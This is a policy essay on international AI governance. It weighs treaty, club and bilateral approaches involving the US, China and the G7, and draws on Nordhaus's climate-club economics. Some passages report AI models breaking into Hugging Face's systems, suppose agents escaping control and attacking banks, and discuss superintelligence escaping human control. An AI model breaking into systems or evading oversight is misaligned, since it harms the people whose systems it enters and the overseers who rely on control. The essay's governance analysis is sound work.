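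An executive council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could later add other countries with power over AI development, but would stay small so it could change the rules quickly. Countries that joined would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and then take stronger action to disrupt the project.

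The main limits apply to training and are measured in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24, four times the upper limit, so the ban would cover new models on the scale of some already released by 2025. Owners would also have to keep chips in a monitored facility if the group was more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025.

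Limits on computing power would weaken over time if researchers kept finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a developer could match a model trained at the upper limit with a run too small to need approval. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence, and this restriction is one of its most controversial parts.

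This treaty would also create a club, with China as a founder. It offers benefits to members, withholds chips from outsiders, and leaves the main decisions to two governments. That is hard to reconcile with the equality among states that Beijing's white paper calls for. China might accept this inconsistency, since it already accepts a privileged position as a permanent member of the UN Security Council. But a Brazilian or Kenyan official who objects to seven countries writing the rules is unlikely to accept two countries writing them.

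Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and everyone would lose some useful AI. They also write that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures that could lead to the full treaty in stages.

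The whole design is more persuasive the more likely superintelligence is to escape human control. Anyone who finds even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, as Scher and colleagues do, can justify very large sacrifices. If the main worry is criminals misusing AI, China would need to control dangerous models, but both powers wouldn't need to stop building better ones.

### Red lines that scientists from both sides accept

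Some Chinese and Western scientists have already agreed on what AI systems should never do. They did so through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), whose participants include the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, of Canada, and Andrew Yao, of China. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its developers about whether it could do these things. The statement asks governments to enforce these limits through domestic rules and international cooperation.

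The scientists went further in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (September 2024). A public good differs from a club good in that nobody can be excluded from its benefits. If one country prevents an AI system from spreading across the internet, every other country is safer, including those that contributed nothing. Countries therefore tend to do too little and hope that others will do more. IDAIS called for AI safety institutes, emergency preparations, and independent research on how to verify developers' safety claims.

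These statements bind no government, and researchers who attend such meetings are probably more worried about AI than most of their colleagues. Still, the statements are some evidence that Chinese and Western experts see similar enough dangers that they could agree on a common rule. Xi's language about human control in Shanghai was also close to that of the statements. The Hugging Face breach suggests that the red line on cyberattacks addresses a real problem.

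### Whether China would comply, and whether it would slow down

The most obvious objection is that China might sign an agreement and then break it. If the Communist Party controls Chinese labs, as Anthropic believes, it could order them to help hide the cheating. Beijing is also protective of its sovereignty, and inspectors under the MIRI treaty would at first need continuing physical access to chips, which goes far beyond anything Beijing has offered in its speeches on AI.

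Scher and colleagues assume that each power will suspect the other of hiding chips, so they would let both use their own intelligence agencies to look for violations instead of relying on voluntary declarations. China has accepted foreign inspectors before, as a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Leaving China out of an agreement wouldn't make it behave better.

A broken promise can still be worse than no promise if others stop work because they believe it while the cheat continues. The members could reduce this danger by limiting their own developers only as fast as they become able to check on China's. The case for including China therefore depends more on how much they could check, and by what methods, than on whether they trust the Chinese government.

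Another worry is that China would use negotiations to slow its rival. An equal limit on future models would set the leader back more, because the leader would give up an advantage that it might have extended. A supporter of Amodei's coalition could say that Beijing would be using negotiations to catch up after its own research had failed to close the gap. This is a good reason to refuse a pause that starts before the details are settled, but a weaker reason to refuse talks, which don't oblige anyone to stop training. The objection also holds only if the leader could otherwise keep its lead and use the time safely. Beijing is suspicious too, because it sees American security policy as an attempt to contain its technology, and it could view a limit on training as part of that attempt.

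China's enthusiasm for AI is a harder problem. The first of the four points in Xi's speech was about innovation and growth, and he compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with "both speed and stability". He proposed no limit on training. Among the experts whom Tanner and colleagues summarised, some thought Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously only once they saw evidence of AGI, while others thought recent American models had already begun to change their minds. The experts did note that Chinese AI law covers misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, the same categories that appear in international safety reports.

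Trump rejects a slowdown too, so neither including China in a regime nor excluding it would by itself produce one. For now this rules out a treaty like MIRI's, but narrower rules that let both countries keep building remain possible, such as the mechanism for reporting serious accidents that American and Chinese officials have been discussing. The experts at the July discussion suggested that Washington and Beijing could also cooperate on how to respond when an open-weight model causes an incident and how to report AI risks that could spread through the financial system. They doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much without such agreements.

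## The case for starting with a club and opening it later

A treaty like MIRI's can't start until Washington and Beijing both agree to it, and neither wants one. A few willing states could instead start a club with rules they already accept, publish the conditions for joining, and admit any state that meets them, including China. Amodei's coalition would also judge how its members treat their own people, but an open club would set only safety conditions, such as testing models before release and reporting serious accidents. The Chinese government could meet such conditions without changing its political system.

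Outsiders will apply only if joining leaves them better off than staying out. Economists who study climate change have worked on this problem for years, and much of the thinking about AI clubs borrows from them.

### Why voluntary agreements unravel

In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) blamed free-riding for the failure of the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. Emission cuts are a public good, like the safety measures that IDAIS discussed, so each country is tempted to leave them to others.

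Suppose that a tonne of carbon dioxide does γ dollars of damage worldwide, and that a country with a share θ of the world economy suffers the same share of the damage. Acting alone, it will set a carbon price of

θ × γ

If γ is $25, a country with a tenth of the world economy will pay up to $2.50 to avoid emitting a tonne, although the world would gain from any cut that costs less than $25. The average price, weighted by country size, is γ times the sum of all countries' θ². Ten equal countries would therefore reach only 10% of the efficient price. Nordhaus put the figure at about 12% for the real distribution of GDP.

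Countries can do somewhat better by cooperating, because each partner then counts the other's damage as well as its own. But each new member raises the joint price, and with it the amount a member saves by leaving. In Nordhaus's simplest model, with identical countries, only groups of two or three are stable. He also ran a more detailed simulation that started with the countries bound by Kyoto and had no penalty for leaving, and the group collapsed every time.

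The comparison with AI safety is imperfect because an AI accident may hit the developer's own country first and hardest, so its government has more reason to act alone on AI safety than on carbon emissions.

### What a small penalty changes

Nordhaus proposed that members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a small tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff would apply to shoes as well as steel, because its purpose is to make staying out expensive.

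He illustrated this with the choice facing the United States if every other rich country had joined and the agreed price was $25 a tonne. The figures are net benefits in billions of dollars a year:

| Tariff on non-members | US joins | US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

The United States does better by letting others cut emissions unless a climate club charges a tariff to countries outside it. With the tariff, the United States would lose $15.6 billion a year in trade by staying out, and would gain $36.7 billion by joining and charging the tariff to the countries still outside.

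Nordhaus then simulated 15 countries and regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. No region joined when the tariff was zero. At a carbon price of $25, a 1% tariff left six regions outside, while tariffs of 2% or more brought in every region. At $50, a tariff of 5% or more achieved over 90% of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff didn't bring in every region, and at mid-range tariffs the average carbon price was lower than under the $50 target, because so many regions accepted the tariff instead of joining. China joined in 63% of the combinations that included a tariff, compared with 70% for the United States and 83% for the European Union.

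If AI works similarly, a mild penalty could keep many members in a club that asks only for accident reports, but a club that asks developers to stop training would need a severe penalty.

However, there are good reasons to doubt that an AI club would work so neatly. In Nordhaus's model, countries outside the club never retaliate, because he assumes that governments have first changed trade law to forbid it. They also choose only whether to join a single agreement, so none of them can set up a rival. China has already set up WAICO, and it could respond to a penalty by restricting exports of rare-earth minerals, as it did during its trade dispute with the United States in 2025.

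Members also profit from charging the tariff, whereas in an AI club, American developers would lose sales whenever their government denied a country access to models. Nordhaus pointed out that most sanctions hurt the country imposing them, so it is always tempted to make exceptions.

He also left out catastrophic thresholds, where damage becomes unlimited once emissions pass some point. Loss of control over AI might resemble such a threshold more than gradual warming. If one uncontrolled system is enough to cause a disaster, a club that covers 90% of developers doesn't necessarily remove 90% of the danger.

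### The climate club that the G7 built

The G7 took up the idea of a climate club in 2022, at the urging of the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz. The club opened in December 2023 with 36 members, including Chile, Kenya and Indonesia, but without China or India. Its members compare policies and work on common definitions of low-emission steel and cement. They don't have to charge a common carbon price, and they impose no tariff on non-members.

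The climate club shows that the G7 can attract many more countries within a year and a half when it asks little of them. The Hiroshima AI Process has done the same with its friends group. But China lost nothing by staying out of the climate club. An AI club that copied only the open membership would probably also require little of its members and leave China with nothing to lose by staying out.

### Who would join an AI club

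A state has reason to join if

access gained + penalties avoided > compliance cost + strategic loss

Strategic loss is the power or independence a state gives up, for instance by letting inspectors see its laboratories or relying on a competitor's technology. The numbers below are illustrative, and their units are arbitrary.

| State | Access gained | Penalties avoided | Compliance cost | Strategic loss | Result |
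|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 < 8, stays out |
| Middle power | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 > 3, joins |
| Rival that helped to write the rules | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 > 5, joins |
| The same rival, once it has good models of its own | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 < 5, stays out |
| Middle power that the rival threatens to punish | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 < 7, stays out |

The same offer can therefore attract middle powers but not China. The founders could raise the penalty for staying out, but China might retaliate. They could reduce China's strategic loss from joining by giving it a say in the rules, but that would slow them down. Waiting also weakens the offer, because access becomes less attractive as China's models improve.

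The scenario in the last row is plausible. Canada wants to increase its exports to China by 50% by the end of the decade, according to The Business Times' *China-Canada relations more stable, Carney says as he meets Xi* (2026). China recently extended tariff relief on Canadian canola meal, lobsters, crabs and peas for two years. If Beijing disliked an AI club that Canada joined, it could let that relief lapse.

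Nordhaus's work also gives a reason to publish one set of conditions instead of negotiating with each applicant. Suppose three countries share a gain of 300 equally. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then make one of them a better offer, and so on without end. A trusted-partner scheme in which Washington negotiates with each ally separately invites this kind of bargaining. If every member gets the same access for meeting the same conditions, members have less to bargain over.

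### Certifying countries

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a club of this kind for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They call the approach jurisdictional certification, because it certifies countries and leaves each government to supervise its own companies.

1. Governments create an international AI organisation, which sets minimum standards for how a state should oversee civilian AI.
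2. The organisation examines whether each state has adequate rules and enforces them, and it certifies those that do.
3. Certified states refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states.
4. They can also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified states.
5. The organisation can make these trade rules a condition of certification, so that each new member adds to the pressure on those still outside.

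Members thus gain access to markets and chips that outsiders lose. Aviation has a similar system, in which the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and countries can restrict flights by airlines from places with poor oversight. China is a member, which suggests Beijing doesn't object to the method as such.

The import ban would put little pressure on a Chinese developer that mostly serves Chinese customers. Nordhaus found the same weakness in a comparable climate proposal, a duty on the carbon content of imports. Such duties have little effect on American power stations, for example, because the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity. Customs officers enforcing the ban would also struggle to tell whether a company had used uncertified AI to design a product. Refusing to export chips would put more pressure on the Chinese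 developer.

The proposal covers only civilian AI. This makes it easier for rivals to accept, but it would not address the military uses that worry Amodei.

### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is modeled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953. The United States led the world in nuclear technology at the time, and Eisenhower offered to help other countries use it peacefully while limiting the danger from weapons.

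Under O'Keefe's plan, the United States and its allies would make three commitments. Members would regulate their own frontier developers to protect public safety. They would also share the benefits of safe AI widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. Finally, they would work together to stop non-members from undercutting these efforts, using measures such as controlling AI chip exports and protecting models from theft.

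This plan relies more on generosity than certification does. A government that has no frontier developers to regulate can comply easily and receive useful technology in return. China would have to restrain its own large companies in exchange for technology it is already trying to make at home, so the deal is much less attractive to China.

The nuclear precedent also shows a danger in sharing. Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear test. An AI club could reduce this risk by offering access to models on members' servers while keeping control of the weights and chips. But the founders could withdraw that access at any time, which makes it less attractive to a country worried about depending on them.

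### What the companies offered at Évian

The heads of the leading AI companies proposed their own version at the G7 lunch in June. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum to set accepted standards for testing, and Hassabis called for "a U.S.-led standards body" working closely with other democracies, according to Axios' *New global order* (2026). Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters he hoped common standards would help secure continued access to frontier models.

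Altman made the bargain more explicit in the Financial Times on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes his proposal for a forum that "makes the technology available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". This would be a club in the full sense, with access to frontier AI as the benefit of membership.

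OpenAI has been less consistent about China. In May, hours before Trump met Xi, Lehane said the company would support a US-led global body that included China, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). After the Évian lunch, he described the forum as a place for "different democratic countries" to work together. A club that opened later could reconcile the two statements, but in his remarks at Évian, Lehane did not explain how a forum of democracies would become a body that includes China.

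Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argued in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) that the G7 should accept the companies' offer, but that governments and civil society should help set the standards and compliance should be compulsory. He thought the companies mainly wanted to avoid differing national rules. He would also use the standard-setting process to make them open their infrastructure to competitors and submit to audits.

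Wheeler doesn't discuss China, but his demand for enforcement fits Nordhaus's finding that voluntary clubs achieve little. He points to the Financial Action Task Force, an anti-money-laundering body that blacklists countries, and to the Basel Committee, which sets capital rules for banks. He credits the G7 with creating the Basel Committee after the 2008 financial crisis, but central bankers from the Group of Ten set it up in 1974. The committee still supports the case for opening a club later, because it admitted China in 2009.

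### Carney's financial model

An OpenAI official told Semafor that at Évian Mark Carney compared the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to look for risks to the global financial system. A similar board for technology could watch for dangerous AI capabilities and recommend rules for national regulators to enforce.

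The way China joined the Financial Stability Board is probably the best precedent for starting with a club and opening it later. The G7 founded the board's predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, in 1999. In 2009, during the financial crisis, the forum admitted China and the other G20 countries that were not yet members, and the G20 turned it into the present board.

The precedent supports opening a club later, but gives less support to publishing conditions and waiting for applicants. China joined alongside other large economies, after a crisis had persuaded existing members that they needed them. China also gave up little by joining, because the board can't compel its members to do anything. And the founders had no wish to keep China out of banking, whereas several G7 governments want to keep it behind in AI.

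Carney has since spoken to Xi about the subject, at a meeting on 17 November before the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The next day Carney called the lack of global AI governance "an enormous risk" and said countries should at least develop ways to monitor AI incidents and share lessons from them, according to NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"*. Pollak, in *Carney calls lack of global AI rules an 'enormous risk'*, noted that the official Canadian summary recorded agreement on the importance of cooperating, but no new regulator or treaty.

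That is a small result, but sharing lessons from incidents is a sensible place to begin because it would require much less of China than inspections or limits on training would.

### Burnham's compact

Andy Burnham's plan would bring China in earlier. At the United Nations in September, he promised to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. On 30 November he set out principles for what he calls a compact, including human control, transparency and independent verification, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*. He wants G20 leaders to agree on the compact at their Manchester summit in November 2027.

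Burnham's method is still partly club-like. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports his recollection that in the 2008 crisis the G20 formed small working groups to agree on principles, which each country then put into practice. A senior figure familiar with the British discussions described the approach as almost "a coalition of the willing", according to enikos.gr. Much would depend on whether similar groups on AI included China while they were still drafting principles.

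Chinese officials could reasonably doubt Burnham's description of Britain as an "honest broker", because on the day he spoke at the UN he also announced a partnership with the US Department of War to speed up the use of AI in defence (The Business Times, *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*). Britain's respected AI Security Institute gives him technical credibility, but Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from the institute, which suggests Britain has limited influence over American companies.

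Both Washington and Beijing would have to agree to the compact. When Burnham takes over from Trump in Miami this month, he will probably start private talks rather than make any major move. He has acknowledged that the world can't wait until the Manchester summit to act. A small group could save a year by starting work before then, as long as it left some decisions open until China joined.

### Would the door really open?

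The main objection is that the founders will write rules a rival can't accept, so it won't join even if it's allowed to. Nordhaus's own results show how this could happen. Leaving trade effects aside, he estimated that the European Union would prefer a carbon price of $38 a tonne, the United States $28 and China only $14. Countries in his model generally break even at about twice the price they prefer, so China would be worse off at Europe's price than with no carbon price at all, and only the threat of tariffs could make it join.

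AI rules could be similarly lopsided. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presents new laws in California, New York and Illinois as groundwork for a global framework led by the United States. Those laws may well be sensible, but Beijing would see them as American rules.

China sometimes accepts rules that others wrote. It applied to rejoin the world trading system in 1986 and entered the World Trade Organization in 2001. It accepted terms stricter in some respects than those for existing members because it wanted secure access to foreign markets. It joined the International Atomic Energy Agency, one of Altman's models, in 1984, 27 years after the agency began work and 20 years after its own first nuclear test. These cases count against the claim that China will never join a body it didn't found. But China took well over a decade to join each one,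 and Amodei fears a catastrophic AI incident within months.

An AI club has another problem if its main benefit is access to the best chips and models, because admitting China would mean giving it what supporters of a democratic lead most want to withhold. Even if China met every published condition, an American president who wanted the largest possible lead would have a strong reason to keep it out, and could do so if the club admitted members by consensus.

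For that reason, an offer of later membership is more believable when the founders can safely share the benefits with a rival. Incident alerts, testing methods and the right to sell AI products in members' markets are safer to share than advanced chips. The founders could offer those three benefits to any state that meets the safety conditions and keep a separate, narrower arrangement for chips. China would then have less to gain from joining, but its officials would have more reason to believe the offer.

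The founders could make their promise to open the club even more believable by letting an independent body judge applications within a fixed time, so that no member could stall one indefinitely. They could also invite Chinese experts to comment on the rules before adopting them. China would not have to join at the start, but the founders would have to give up some control over who gets in. The United States would have to give up the most, and in the autumn it declined even a French proposal for a group confined to the G7.

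## The American case against a club, and what the other six can do alone

The Trump administration objects to new international bodies for AI even when only its allies belong to them. It turned down the French group, which would have had no Chinese member, so distrust of Beijing can't explain the refusal. The administration thinks it can make AI safer sooner by dealing with American companies and talking to China directly.

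### Why Washington doesn't want a new body

A White House official said the United States would press other G20 members not to create new institutions for governing AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). The official spoke before a G20 meeting on AI that opened in North Carolina on 1 September, the first of a series leading up to the Miami summit. Canada indicated that it would argue for balancing innovation with safety and public trust. Trump's rejection of "globalist regulation" at the APEC summit in November was consistent with the US position.

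The United States has serious reasons to object to an international regulator. The most capable models come mostly from American companies, so the regulator would spend most of its time on them. Other governments would gain influence over those companies but have few comparable ones of their own to restrain in return. If the regulator had to approve each model, an American developer would have to wait for approval while a Chinese developer outside the arrangement kept working. A regulator that starts with a narrow mandate may also seek a broader one once it has staff and a budget.

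Treasury Secretary Bessent adds a security argument. In a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, he said American labs' lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. If he is right, slowing those labs would make America's allies less safe too.

This is a good reason not to make American companies wait for foreign permission. It is a weaker reason to refuse a group that only compares test results and passes on warnings, since sharing a warning about a past accident doesn't delay the next model. The June order also invites developers to show models to American officials before release, so the administration accepts some delay when its own officials do the checking.

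In the week of the North Carolina meeting, the chair of the Financial Stability Board told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. Stan finds the timing awkward for Washington because the warning came through a multilateral body. But the administration was objecting to new bodies, and it could reasonably reply that existing institutions had spotted the problem without help from an AI regulator.

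### The accord with American companies

At home, the administration can point to quick results. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed its accord at the end of September. CNA (2026), citing a White House statement, reported that the companies' representatives met members of Trump's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on dates for carrying it out.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
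|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance |

The first deadlines fall about three months after the signing. By comparison, Burnham hopes G20 leaders will agree on principles in November 2027, which national governments would still have to put into practice. If Amodei is right that a catastrophic incident could be only months away, an imperfect control in January may be more useful than a better one two years later.

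The controls also address a real problem. They are meant to monitor a model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intended) and to stop it from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face.

However, the deadlines concern staff, procedures and meetings, and none sets a level of safety that a model has to reach. Each company hires its own auditor, and a committee of its own board reviews compliance. A company that missed a date would face embarrassment but no fine. The first useful evidence will be whether an auditor reports something a company would have preferred to keep quiet, or whether a company delays a model because of its auditor's findings.

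Part of the American approach sounds firmer than the accord. Trump's task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. If companies comply, the US government will soon know more about AI accidents than any other government.

Allies would have to rely on what Washington chose to tell them. At the December meeting, officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Banks in Frankfurt and Tokyo, which depend on encryption as much as banks in New York do, can accept that assurance or try to check it themselves, but the accord gives them no right to see the evidence.

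### Talking to Beijing directly

MIRI's treaty centres on the United States and China because they are the countries most able to build dangerous systems. The Trump administration has similarly concluded that it should talk to China, although it rejects the limits MIRI wants. Two governments can set up a hotline faster than 20 can agree on a communiqué, and they can discuss secrets that neither would share with a large conference.

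The talks grew out of Trump's state visit to Beijing in May. China confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI, and South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) attributed this to a shared worry about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing the technology. Asia Times (2026) reported that, by July, the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property were expected to top the agenda for Xi's September visit to Washington. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that the United States wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race. They also expected Washington to tighten its controls on China whatever happened at the summit.

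Late on 25 September, after the two presidents had met, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. It also announced a channel for the two governments to contact each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough or what each side would have to tell the other. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

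Bessent gave a fuller account on 10 November, in remarks prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A few days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, VOA described the incident channel as not yet operational.

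The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent gave CNBC two different versions of the presidents' agreement on military AI. In one, humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while in the other, AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". An air-defence system that selects and fires at a single incoming drone without human approval would break the first rule but probably not the second. No written statement from the talks settles which version the presidents meant.

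A more solid precedent dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment is narrower than the one Bessent described, but the White House included it in its published account.

| Subject | Who has described it | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| A formal dialogue on AI | Both governments | What it is meant to produce |
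| An incident channel | The White House and Bessent | Which incidents count, and what each side must report |
| An exchange of testing practices | Bessent, as something he expected | Whether any exchange has taken place |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent, in an interview | The exact wording, and whether Beijing understands it the same way |

Even the modest items could be valuable. Suppose an American company loses control of a group of AI agents during a test, and they break into a Chinese bank. Officials in Beijing might think the US government had attacked. A call within the hour could prevent them from retaliating, if they believed it.

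The channel would do less for other countries. If the same agents broke into a Japanese hospital, Japan would depend on Washington or the company to pass on the warning. The talks also leave both countries' developers free to decide how much to test their models. The next chance to put more in writing is in Miami, where Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year.

The administration expects to exchange testing methods and incident alerts with Beijing, so its refusal of a G7 group set up to work on the same two subjects looks odd. It could argue that allies don't need a special channel to avoid mistaking each other's accidents for attacks. That would explain why it gives China priority, but not why it turned the allies down.

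### What happened to the French proposal

France wanted the G7 to set up a high-level group to test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. Its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, sought commitments at two ministerial meetings in September and October, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026).

The chair's statement from the October meeting shows how far she got. 春夏冬 reports that it covered both misuse, including cyberattacks and help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. The ministers discussed what developers could do at every stage of a model's life, including before release. The statement pointed to existing bodies for the practical work, such as national institutes, an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI, and the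 main standards organisations, with developers cooperating voluntarily.

The high-level group, still only an option, would have been most useful for coordinating governments in an emergency. A model that could break common encryption would worry digital ministers, cybersecurity agencies, central banks and diplomats at the same time, but the G7 deals with each through a separate channel.

Reports of the meeting differed. Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* described an agreement to strengthen cooperation and consider common methods for assessing risks. Two weeks later, Le Hénanff told the French Senate that her efforts had not succeeded, because Washington wanted to follow its own approach. Both accounts can be true, since ministers can agree to consider something that one of them later refuses to sign. But hers deserves more weight on whether anyone made a commitment,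 because she was the one asking for it.

She said the Americans had asked the others to wait for the results of their own assessment. A White House official, speaking anonymously, told Politico Europe that the proposal was also vaguely defined and could create unnecessary bureaucracy. The official pointed instead to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which brings together government and industry.

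The complaint about vagueness is fair, because the chair's statement didn't specify which models the group would test, who would pay, or what would happen if a model failed. But a group with so few powers could hardly have slowed American developers. The administration's better argument is that vague bodies tend to grow and are easier to refuse than to close. France could meet that objection with a narrower proposal, such as a rota of officials on call for serious incidents.

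The American official wasn't alone in preferring existing bodies. 春夏冬 points out that building on current work suits Japan, which can bring its Hiroshima process along, whereas a new organisation would start a contest over who designs and leads it. Unlike the American official, though, Japan still wants the G7 to coordinate more.

France intends to return to the talks in December. It has little time, because the United States takes over the G7 presidency on 1 January and will then set the agenda. Le Hénanff has said that France will also pursue the idea in Europe through INESIA, its national AI safety institute, and Inria, a public research institute for computing.

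### Two declarations without Washington

Other leaders had already started to organise outside the G7. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal, published in full in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The 22 signatories come from 20 countries and the European Commission. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release by independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability levels.

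Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). So far that is only a hope, because the appeal is not binding and leaves governments to negotiate which capability levels would trigger a meeting, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out.

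Macron's gathering on 9 November produced the Paris Call, which the Dutch government published as the Paris Declaration. Six countries signed it: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. According to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promised to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and testing tools. Bessent took part in the discussion, but the United States didn't sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

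The Paris Call goes further than the September appeal in one respect, because it includes companies. Ten signed, and BetaKit reports that they agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go badly wrong. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Every G7 country has at least one company on the list, although only two G7 governments signed.

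CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak. It sets no shared risk limits, meaning agreed levels of danger at which a company would have to withhold a model or shut it down. Without them, each company decides when a test result is bad enough to act. A shutdown promise is still useful because a company that has prepared for a shutdown can carry one out faster, but the public can't tell in advance when the company would do so.

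The two lists of signatories also show that "the other six" are not yet a group:

| G7 member | Call for Control, at its launch | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Signed | Signed |
| France | – | Signed |
| Germany | Signed | – |
| Italy | – | – |
| Japan | – | – |
| United Kingdom | – | – |
| United States | – | – |

Both texts are open to new signatures, and a government may have left them unsigned for reasons unrelated to their content. Britain, for example, has its own compact to promote. Still, the six have not shown that they can agree on a text without Washington, even one that requires almost nothing of them. Smaller countries have been more consistent. Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed both texts. South Africa signed both the September appeal and the agreement founding China's WAICO, so it evidently doesn't think it has to choose a side.

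### Testing models that others own

The six have the most to offer in testing. Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the leading models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The institute can hire good scientists and design difficult tests, but it can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access.

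In September the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had judged them secure. It reversed the decision in October after British lobbying. Anthropic had earlier failed to share its latest Mythos model with the institute, reportedly without explanation, and the episode suggests that government pressure may have been a factor. An American company may want to cooperate with foreign testers but still stop when its government asks.

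Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that the institute could now test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The six could reduce this weakness by testing what they can get without permission. They can download open-weight models, including Chinese ones, and test American models after release as paying customers. They would then know a good deal about Chinese open-weight models but might not find out that an American model was dangerous until the public had it.

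### Using the market

Governments can regulate what a developer sells in their countries without its goodwill. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, wherever they are based. It allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. An American developer that wants European customers therefore has a strong reason to comply, whatever the US government's position on international regulation.

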